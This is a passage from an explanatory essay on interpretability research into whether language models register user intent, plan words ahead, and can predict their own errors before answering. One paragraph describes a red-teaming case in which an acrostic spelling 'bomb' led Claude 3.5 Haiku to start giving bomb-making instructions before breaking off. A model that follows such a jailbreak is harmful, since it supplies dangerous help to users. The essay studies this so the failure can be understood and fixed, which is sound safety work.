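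These scores are well below those for reading the intent itself. The tasks and measures differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but their order makes sense because the intent is in the prompt, whereas success also depends on words the model has not yet written.

The same study shows that wording matters for larger models too. Dong and colleagues gave models ten versions of each prompt, with changes in phrasing, an added requirement or a slightly different target such as a new word count. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it followed all ten versions for only about 78% of them. GPT-5 can therefore follow one version of a prompt and fail on another. The result does not show that the altered prompts were harder for GPT-5, because ten independent attempts at the original success rate would all succeed only 66% of the time.

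### Recognising a mental state and applying it

Researchers can also test registering and acting separately by asking a model different questions about the same situation, without examining its internals. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character lacks a piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable.

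GPT-5 and several other large models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions about what the character knew, but did at least 30% worse at predicting what the character would do. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, got 84.1% of the predictions right. Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on knowledge, 24% on behaviour and 17% on whether the behaviour was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. Claude 3 Haiku's last two scores are far below that, which means it usually chose the wrong option, as though Mary could see inside the can.

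In a retest reported in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's mental state in 99.4% of the stories but predicted the behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. Reminding the model of the mental state raised accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, much as an explicit statement of the sender's intent helped in Kwon's experiment. Giving it answered examples instead raised that accuracy to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

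These stories test whether a model can track the beliefs of fictional characters, and they have a limitation that Kwon's method does not. The question "Is Mary aware of the mould?" draws attention to her awareness, so a model could work out the answer when asked but never represent it while predicting what Mary will do. High scores on the awareness question therefore do not prove that the model had this information when it made its prediction and ignored it.

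Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, examined hidden states as well as behaviour. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters decided whether to use a tool, which was either a calculator or search. A model counted as needing the tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, the models' decisions about using the calculator did not match their need for it in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. Qwen3-8B mostly used the calculator when it didn't need it, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to use it when it did.

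Probes could often predict both whether the model needed a tool and whether it would call one, but in the late layers the two directions were nearly at right angles. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the step from recognising the need to acting on it. Their method partly builds in this result, because they trained the first probe to predict the actual need. Wherever that probe is accurate, any remaining error has to fall in the second step. The probe may also be detecting something as simple as the length of the numbers, which predicts which sums the model will get wrong but may not affect whether it uses a calculator.

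*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that, in a medical case, probes could detect signs of failure but steering with a fixed direction did not correct the answers. Kwon's recognition result is stronger than most of this evidence because steering did change the replies. His null result for support resembles the medical case.

The largest model in Kwon's study has 32 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot run the same test on leading commercial models because their developers do not release the hidden states. Behavioural tests show only that larger models also miss what users leave unsaid. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of unstated requirements, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. GPT-5 did better than the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The scores do not show how many of the failures involved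 a requirement the model had registered.

### Whether this amounts to a check

Kwon's experiments show that a network can represent what the user wants, at least for a few simple intents. They only hint that it represents the coming answer, through the acknowledging words that become readable at layer 28. A check would also need to compare the two, but the experiments don't test for a comparison and their results don't require one. A request in French usually gets a French reply because the prompt makes French words more probable, without any step that compares the two languages. A wish for recognition could make "Congratulations" more probable in the same way, but when the model's tendency to offer help is stronger, the reply offers help instead.

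Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, come closer to testing whether models compare their output with the request. They trained probes to detect whether a text satisfied a request, using nine kinds of instruction and three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Before the reply began, the probes did no better than chance. During the reply, their accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.95, peaking at the token that marks the end. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor their compliance while writing and do not plan it beforehand.

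The first half of that result does not support the conclusion about planning. Rocchetti and Ferrara took the replies from a fixed collection instead of having the models write them, and they paired the same requests with suitable and unsuitable replies. Before a reply begins, the model's hidden state depends only on the request, so it cannot contain information about which reply will follow. The probe would have scored at chance even if the model had planned a suitable reply of its own.

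A 20-word sentence complies with a request for 20 words but not with a request for five, so a probe cannot detect compliance with such instructions from the text alone. The hidden states it reads must combine information about the request and the text. Probes trained on one kind of instruction transferred poorly to most others, which is evidence against a single general check. In the Qwen model, some signals were stronger in ordinary text with no instruction, so those probes may have picked up general features of language. Rocchetti and Ferrara did not test whether the information about compliance changes what a model writes next. That information becomes available only once there is text to compare with the request.

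## How much of the answer is settled before the first word

A model can compare its answer with the request before writing the first word only if its hidden states already contain some information about that answer. Rocchetti and Ferrara could not look for such information because their models did not write the replies. Other researchers have looked for it in models that were writing their own text, often rhyming verse, where the word at the end of a line constrains the words before it.

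### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for internal planning. First, the model's hidden states must represent a later word early on, and this representation must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context in which the word fits, which they call backward planning. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" meets both conditions if it represents "accountant" before writing anything and that representation causes it to write "an" and then "accountant".

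Backward planning is the harder condition to meet. A model continuing the phrase "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the early representation does not affect the choice of the word before "Austin".

A model that does not plan improvises, choosing each word only when that word is due. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) test which of the two a model is doing. They look for features (directions in the hidden states that each tend to stand for one concept) that promote a later word. They subtract such a feature at an early position and let the model continue. If the next word changes, at least one word after it also changes, and the later word disappears, the model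 was planning. If the subtraction works only when made just before the later word, the model was improvising.

An observer can often predict a later word that the model has not planned. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict numbers far ahead, but the model can work out each one when it gets there. Similarly, anyone reading the request for three explorers can predict that the list will have three entries.

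### What a probe can predict from the prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an answer a probe can predict before the model writes any of it. Their probes were small neural networks that read the hidden states from which the model predicts its first token. They used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four trained to follow instructions and four only pretrained.

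The probes used these states to predict how long the answer would be, how many steps a maths solution would take, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after a one-sentence explanation. In the instruction-trained models, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual ones, and the predictions of the animal and the option were clearly better than guessing. Accuracy dropped on prompts from a different collection but stayed above guessing. Within a model family, the probes did better on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

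Much of this information could come from the prompt. A hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one, so a probe that estimates difficulty can predict the number of steps even if the model has planned none of them. Dong and colleagues did not test whether the information influences the answer, which they call the main open question.

The animal is a better test, because a story's opening sentence usually leaves many animals possible. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this part with 1,000 story openings. In Llama-3-8B, a probe predicted which of four common animals would appear with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1.0 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced the hidden states at the last token of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Across the models they tested, the story switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and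 usually the animal did not change.

The information the probe found therefore had little influence on which animal the model named. The experiment does not rule out a plan, because the model could still read the rest of the prompt and may have arrived at its original animal from there. But the words before the animal showed no preparation for it either. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", and "small, curious" would fit many other animals.

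Dong and colleagues also followed two of their predictions through an answer, one of the animal and one of whether the answer to a medical exam question would be right. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that a model begins with an outline, then concentrates on local wording and finally returns to the overall answer. The dip may be partly an artefact, because they reused probes trained on the prompts, which may fit the hidden states in the middle of an answer less well. The recovery does not require a plan, since the text written by then has narrowed down what can follow.

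The models' own estimates reflected little of this information. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate an answer's length before writing it, the pretrained models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths. Most instruction-trained models did only slightly better, and all the models' estimates were much less accurate than the probes. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because the actual lengths came from a separate run without a request for an estimate. Still, the result for instruction-following was similar. Models' ratings of their own chances of success were much less accurate than the probes' predictions.

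### Planning one word ahead

The clearest evidence for planning in open models shows planning only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, descriptions of professions and objects and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the models in between improved steadily with size.

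The models had features for the planned words, such as "accountant". When Hanna and Ameisen switched these features off, "an" became less likely. When they made the features five times stronger in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Switching off or boosting the planned-word features had little effect where the right article was "a", which is more common and which the models write by default.

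In another task, the model had to continue a text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Some smaller models wrote "are" and then the correct number, producing "there are 1 dog". These models could subtract, but they either did so too late to choose the verb or did not use the result when choosing it. An internal check depends on timing as much as ability, because a fact that the network works out only while writing it down cannot influence the words before it.

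### The rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic found longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

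When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The ending and the words leading up to it both changed, so the example meets the two conditions for planning. The researchers then injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They also tried the intervention at other positions in the carrot couplet, but it worked only at the line break.

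The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the researchers did not report how strongly they steered the model. This matters because Jacopin found that the best strength varied by a factor of 25 between setups in other models. Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

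### Why the follow-up studies disagree

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a rhyme, they averaged its hidden states for first lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme and added the difference at a single position. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

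To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a rhyming couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what remained. If the model tends to complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light" even when no rhyme is required, the line was leading up to that word. In every model, the completions matched the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

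All 23 models responded to steering at the last word of the first line. This is weak evidence for planning, because changing the hidden state at "wing" is much like changing the word itself. A model that doesn't plan, and uses the first line only when it reaches the rhyme, would also end on a different sound. Changes in the words between "wing" and the rhyme are better evidence, but related meanings could also explain them. "Light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound, so steering towards them could produce a line about light without a planned rhyme.

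Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in couplets. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features that signal the approaching end of the second line cause the network to retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line switched the rhyme about 40% of the time in these models. Without steering, the largest model rhymed successfully about 60% of the time. Steering also changed the rest of the second line, but the changes did not prepare for the new rhyme. When they removed the line's last word and kept steering, the model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original line as after the rewritten one.

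Both teams tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole disagreement. Part of it probably comes from how they tested backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed everything that called for a particular rhyme and compared the result with chance, so even slight preparation would count. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which could hide slight preparation. Together, the results fit a weak tendency to lead up to the rhyme.

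Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a probe can read from a model's hidden states with what the model uses. They trained probes to predict the word that ends the second line of a poem. In Google's Gemma 3 family, a probe at the line break was more accurate than one at the start of the second line, and the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this produced the other poem's rhyme in 63% of lines at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

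In every other model they tested, the replacement at the line break had almost no effect, even in Llama 3.1 70B, where a probe could reliably read the rhyme from the line break. These models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line in all layers. Gemma 3 27B also does this in its earlier layers, but from around layer 30 it takes the rhyme from the line break instead. Five attention heads move most of the information from the last word to the line break.

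Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break had a strong effect, but on the start of the new line rather than its end. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme didn't change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the injected word "around" but still rhymes with the original poem.

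This failure might have come from choosing the wrong features, so Jacopin also ran a test that didn't depend on features. The poems in each pair were identical up to the line break except for the last word, which set a different rhyme. Replacing one poem's entire hidden state at the line break with the other's, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the test was sensitive enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. Jacopin describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" in these models, which is weaker than saying that the original finding is wrong.

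The results conflict less once they are sorted by where the researchers intervened:

| Study | Models | Intervention at the last word of the previous line | Intervention at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No effect | Line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Changed the rhyme in all models | Clear effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
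| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion parameters | Changed the rhyme | Clear effect only in Gemma 3 27B |
| Jacopin | Four open models, up to 2.6 billion parameters | No effect from the features tried | No measurable effect on the rhyme |

Jacopin's replacement left the last word of the previous line in place. A model that takes the rhyme from that word would be unaffected, and both Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui found that most open models work this way. Jacopin's result is therefore compatible with theirs. It is evidence against a small model storing a plan at the line break, but not against every form of planning in that model.

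Size accounts for some of the remaining differences. Larger Qwen-3 models are better at planning "a" and "an", and larger Gemma 3 models hold more information about the rhyme at the line break. But Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and Llama 3.1 70B does not, so size alone does not determine where a model keeps the rhyme. Architecture or training data may also matter, but these experiments do not separate their effects.

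A single model can plan on some tasks and improvise on others. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B improvised when it completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last step. The same model planned on some programming tasks. When asked to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma after the list's name because it was going to specify that element, which has index 1 in Python. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

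### How far ahead the information reaches

Poems and short programs may exaggerate how much models plan, because their endings constrain the middle unusually tightly. Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text. The probes' predictions got steadily worse with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they were no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the probes at the line break did much better, although the rhyming word was also about eight tokens away.

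Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured the distance without training probes for particular words. They trained small models on artificial tasks. For each text, they compressed the computation on the prompt into one code, A, and the state from which the model later predicted a given token into another, B. They then calculated the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

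I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. If the codes are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so every logarithm is zero, which makes the mutual information zero.

On a task with grammar-like rules, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. On a task that required finding a path through a network of points, it stayed high. When the paths were short, the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the destination, as a person might. Training the models to predict several tokens at once should encourage them to look ahead, but it made little difference to how far ahead they looked.

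The path task also shows that a model can have information about an answer without having settled on it. Each network had two correct paths and one decoy. In the short version, the prompt's code had 7.6 times as much information about the correct path that the model did not take as about the decoy, and in the long version it had 1.45 times as much. The model therefore retained some information about an alternative answer that it never wrote, but mutual information does not establish that the model used any of this to choose its path.

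In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B write long lists of guesses at people's heights. The models' hidden states predicted the next few numbers much better than distant ones. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

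Yan and colleagues argue that a prompt written by a person leaves the model uncertain, so it starts with a poor plan and forms a better one as it adds its own text. A simpler explanation is that the lists became repetitive. The researchers always took the most probable token, which often makes models repeat themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict even if the model has no plan.

Their second experiment gives some independent evidence that a model's output can start off wrong and then improve. They showed the models 64 random numbers and asked them to continue the series. When the numbers came from a distribution with a mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, although its later numbers settled close to 10. In this case, the hidden states before the first word reflected the request less accurately than the later ones did.

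### Why a plan is not a check

A model that has planned its output could check the plan against the request before writing, but the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that it does not do so automatically. The prompts called for rhymes, and the researchers injected planned words without regard to whether they rhymed. After a first line ending in "gentle light", the model given "green" wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", fitting the line to the injected word even though it did not rhyme. This shows that a model can fluently carry out a plan that breaks a requirement. It does not prove that the model has no such check, because strong steering could have overridden one that works under normal conditions.

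In Lindsey's "bread" experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 compared a word already in the text with its own earlier internal state, but that state could be wrong. Inserting a representation of bread into that state led the model to accept the word, although the conversation gave no more reason to say it than before.

The same comparison would not catch the error in the list of explorers. If the hidden states contained "Magellan" as a planned name, "Magellan" in the list would match the plan, and the comparison would give the model no basis for rejecting it. A check against the user's intent would have to compare the planned name with "from Spain" and replace the name if it didn't fit, before any of it was written.

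None of these studies tested for this, but researchers could do so with existing methods. They could inject "Magellan" as a planned name into two requests, one for explorers from Spain and one for explorers from Europe, and count how often he appeared in the list. If the network left him out more often when the request was for Spain, and did the same with other explorers from outside Spain, it would be correcting its plan to fit the request.

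## Whether the model can tell beforehand that it will be wrong

A model's hidden states may contain signs that its answer will be wrong, even if the model has not planned the answer. This could happen, for example, when the request names a person the model learned nothing about in training. A pre-generation risk estimate uses such signs to predict, before the model generates the first token of its answer, whether the answer will be wrong. If the estimated risk is high, a system can look the answer up, pass the question to a stronger model or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that something needed is missing or unknown.

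### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The closest known thing to a built-in check before answering is in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at Anthropic asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they removed the chat format and had the model continue the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". In ordinary text, such a phrase nearly always continues with a sport, so pretraining rewards a guess. Later training taught the model to decline to guess when it answers as an assistant.

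The researchers then traced which features led to the first word of the apology. They found a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format seems to activate whatever the user asks, so refusal is the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal, and they also appear to be on by default whenever a name comes up.

When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, the model replied "Basketball". His name activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. So the model declines unless it recognises something, which means it can decline without detecting that it lacks an answer.

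Interventions supported this account. When the researchers boosted the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

Other results fit this explanation less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. They examined only a few prompts and did not measure how often the gate works.

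The mechanism is probably not unique to Claude. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes related features in a much smaller Google model. Ferrando and others had earlier found such features for English in the same model, most clearly at layer 9. The post reports features shared across languages in layers 4 to 10.

### When the name is familiar but the answer is not

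The Anthropic researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined.

Several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to name a paper. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which lifted its default refusal, and then guessed a title because it could not recall one. The guess was plausible because Karpathy works on deep learning.

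A familiar name is a reasonable clue that a model will answer correctly, since it has usually read more facts about people whose names appear often. The clue fails when a question asks for an obscure fact about a famous person. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) cites a study by Cheang and colleagues that found a similar weakness in probes. When a model had partial knowledge of a subject, its hidden states no longer distinguished true statements from made-up ones. In a starker example from the Gemma post, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when answering in Arabic, and steering its recognition features affects this wrong answer too.

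The gate would probably not help with the request for three explorers from Spain, because Magellan is a very familiar name. The researchers did not test whether it responds to gaps other than unfamiliar names, such as the missing articles that most models in FAITHQA overlooked.

A gate also cannot respond to something the network has not yet put together. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a phrase whose initials spell "bomb" and asked it to join the letters and explain how to make one. As far as they could trace, the model produced the letters separately without forming a representation of the whole word. It wrote the word, began to comply and broke off at the start of the next sentence. Features for harmful requests became strongly active only after the model had written that it was describing how to make a bomb and had processed those words as input. When the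 researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature as soon as the word appeared, the model could refuse immediately.

### Estimating the risk from the prompt

The tracing experiments explain single replies, but a developer who wants to act on the risk needs a number for every prompt. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained probes to supply one. Earlier probes had typically learned from one answer per question, marked right or wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev drew ten answers to each question and used the share of wrong ones as the target:

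ŷ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z₁₀) / 10

Each Z is 1 if its sampled answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose the question is who brought Magellan's fleet home, and a model answers "Elcano" with 30% probability and each of seven wrong names with 10% probability. If seven of the ten sampled answers are wrong, the target is 0.7. But a label based only on the most likely answer, Elcano, would be 0, as if the question carried no risk.

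Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 0.7, the target, which is the share of wrong answers, will be exactly 0.7 in 27% of cases and either 0.6 or 0.8 in another 43%. An estimate from a single random answer is much rougher, because it can only be 0 or 1. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that the share of wrong answers has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate of the error rate. Their proof doesn't show whether the hidden states contain enough information to predict that share.

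The best target also depends on how the developer generates answers. A program that always takes the most likely answer would reply "Elcano" every time, so an estimated error risk of 0.7 would be far too high. A program that samples from the model's full distribution, as Miftakhova and Zaytsev did, would be wrong 70% of the time.

Their probe uses the hidden states h₁ to hₙ of the prompt's n tokens at one layer. It gives each token a weight, takes the weighted average of the hidden states and turns that into a probability:

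αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / [exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · hₙ)]

ĥ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

p̂ = σ(w · ĥ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Training determines the lists q and w and the number b. If a prompt had two tokens, with q · h equal to 2 for the first and 0 for the second, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. For comparison, Miftakhova and Zaytsev also used a simpler linear probe that gives all tokens equal weight, so a short question can have little effect on the average when a long passage comes with it.

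The training penalty is lowest when the estimate p̂ equals the target. With a target of 0.7, the penalty is 0.61 for an estimate of 0.7 and 1.39 for an overconfident estimate of 0.99.

### How accurate the estimates are

Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, none larger than about 9 billion parameters, on three collections of questions. SQuAD questions have short answers that appear in a passage, Natural Questions is similar, and HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts. The prompts included the source text, so a wrong answer usually meant that the model had misread or overlooked something. In the question about Michael Batkin, by contrast, the model had no information to begin with.

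Averaging their results over the five models gives these ROC AUC scores:

| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe on the prompt | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention-weighted probe on the prompt, trained on one answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Attention-weighted probe on the prompt, trained on ten answers | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
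| Attention-weighted probe on the finished answer, trained on ten answers | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Asking the model whether it would be wrong was barely better than guessing, as Dong and colleagues also found for instruction-following. Weighting the tokens helped most. Part of that improvement may come from the choice of layer, because the linear probe used the last layer and the signal was often strongest in the middle layers. Training on ten answers added two to three points on the 100-point scale. That gain is less certain on HotpotQA because, for two of the five models, the published scores for both kinds of training match to two decimals. Separately trained probes rarely agree so closely, so the table may repeat some figures.

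Probes that could use the answer beat those that used only the prompt by about 4 points on SQuAD and 7 on HotpotQA. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that the gap widens as answers get longer and need more reasoning, because more of the uncertainty then arises while the model is writing. Consistent with this, the largest gap was on HotpotQA, where the score for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.59 before the answer and 0.73 after it. But there was almost no gap on Natural Questions, and for the largest model the prompt probe did better there than the answer probe (0.82 against 0.77).

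A probe applied before the answer can outperform a later one because the later one used only the hidden states of the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. A few answer tokens may contain less usable information about a difficult passage than the passage itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a detector could perform using both.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, attention-weighted probes on the prompt scored between 0.84 and 0.93 in four models. The probes could have reached these scores without detecting any uncertainty in the models. If a model leans towards "yes", most of its errors occur on questions whose correct answer is "no", so a probe could predict the errors by extracting the correct answer from the passage.

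### Longer answers based on documents

Itkin's results are much less favourable to hidden states. The test used RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that six models wrote from source documents. Annotators had marked every stretch of text that contradicted the source or had no support in it. The texts average about 130 words, and only 5.6% of the words are in marked stretches. A detector has to find those words, whereas Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probes classify a short answer as a whole.

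Itkin trained probes on the hidden states of two of the models that wrote the texts. For comparison, Itkin built a detector from 33 outside measurements per word. These include whether the word appears in the source, whether a separate model judges that the sentence follows from the source, and how surprising a small language model finds the word. The ROC AUC scores were:

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
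|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent network on hidden states | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Recurrent network on outside measurements | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent network on both | 0.75 | 0.79 |

A recurrent network processes the words in order and can use each word's neighbours, which matters because unsupported words come in runs. The next word is also unsupported 90% of the time after an unsupported word, but 0.6% of the time after a supported one. The fairest comparison is therefore between the recurrent networks, where hidden states still do worse by 0.13 to 0.20.

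Itkin concludes from this that a model "does not 'know' it is hallucinating". The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because adding hidden states to the outside measurements made the detector worse, even though it still had all the measurements that worked well alone. The extra 16,384 numbers per word must have made training harder, and the same problem could have weakened the probes that used only hidden states. Itkin did rule out a poor choice of layer as the explanation by testing all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B separately. On a smaller set of texts, the best layer reached only 0.53 with a linear probe and 0.59 with a recurrent network.

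Results also depend on whether hidden states are used to judge single words or whole responses. Itkin cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who reached about 0.87 for whole responses. A network could contain a signal that a summary has an error somewhere without a signal that identifies the error, such as a wrong date. The first signal is enough for a system that only has to decide whether to release the summary.

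Itkin's probes also scored words the model had already written, so they did not test prediction. Miftakhova and Zaytsev ran their pre-generation probe on RAGTruth, with labels for whole responses. It scored 0.56 for Llama-2-7B, 0.65 for Mistral-7B and 0.67 for Llama-2-13B, far below its results on yes-or-no questions. RAGTruth is therefore difficult even when the probe does not have to locate the error. A model can make many different mistakes in a long summary, and the prompt may give little indication of which ones it will avoid.

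### Probes on new kinds of questions

A chat assistant receives questions on many subjects, but Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained and tested a separate probe for each model and dataset. They did not test whether a probe trained on SQuAD would work on HotpotQA. They cite Orgad and colleagues (2025), who found that such error detectors fail to generalize between datasets, and Itkin cites a similar finding by Dubanowska and colleagues (2025). The probes of Heo and colleagues also failed to generalize to new types of instruction.

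Outside measurements do not fully solve this. Itkin's detector scored 0.84 on RAGTruth and averaged 0.81 on text from models left out of its training data. When Itkin trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on PsiloQA, another collection of answers with marked errors, the score fell to 0.63. Training on PsiloQA and testing on RAGTruth gave 0.74. The score fell much less with new models than with new data, so a developer would need labelled examples that resemble what users will ask.

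### Acting on the estimate

Miftakhova and Zaytsev propose using their estimates to decide when to abstain, retrieve information or route to another model, but leave testing these uses to future work. They therefore do not report how many wrong answers a system would avoid or how many right ones it would lose.

Some arithmetic gives an idea of the trade-off. Suppose a model would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a system withholds the answers with the highest estimated risk until it has stopped half of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The ROC AUC then determines how many right answers the system withholds:

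| ROC AUC | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Errors among the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| 0.56 (Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth) | 150 | 290 | 27% |
| 0.65 (average on HotpotQA) | 150 | 205 | 23% |
| 0.78 (average on SQuAD) | 150 | 96 | 20% |

Even at 0.78, the system would block about two right answers for every three wrong ones. A medical service might accept that, but most users of a general assistant would probably find it irritating. At 0.65, it would block more right answers than wrong ones.

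False alarms do less harm with routing, because the user still gets an answer and the developer only pays for an unnecessary call to a stronger model. The same is true of retrieval, but in Miftakhova and Zaytsev's tests the prompt already contained the source text, and retrieving it again would not help a model that had misread it.

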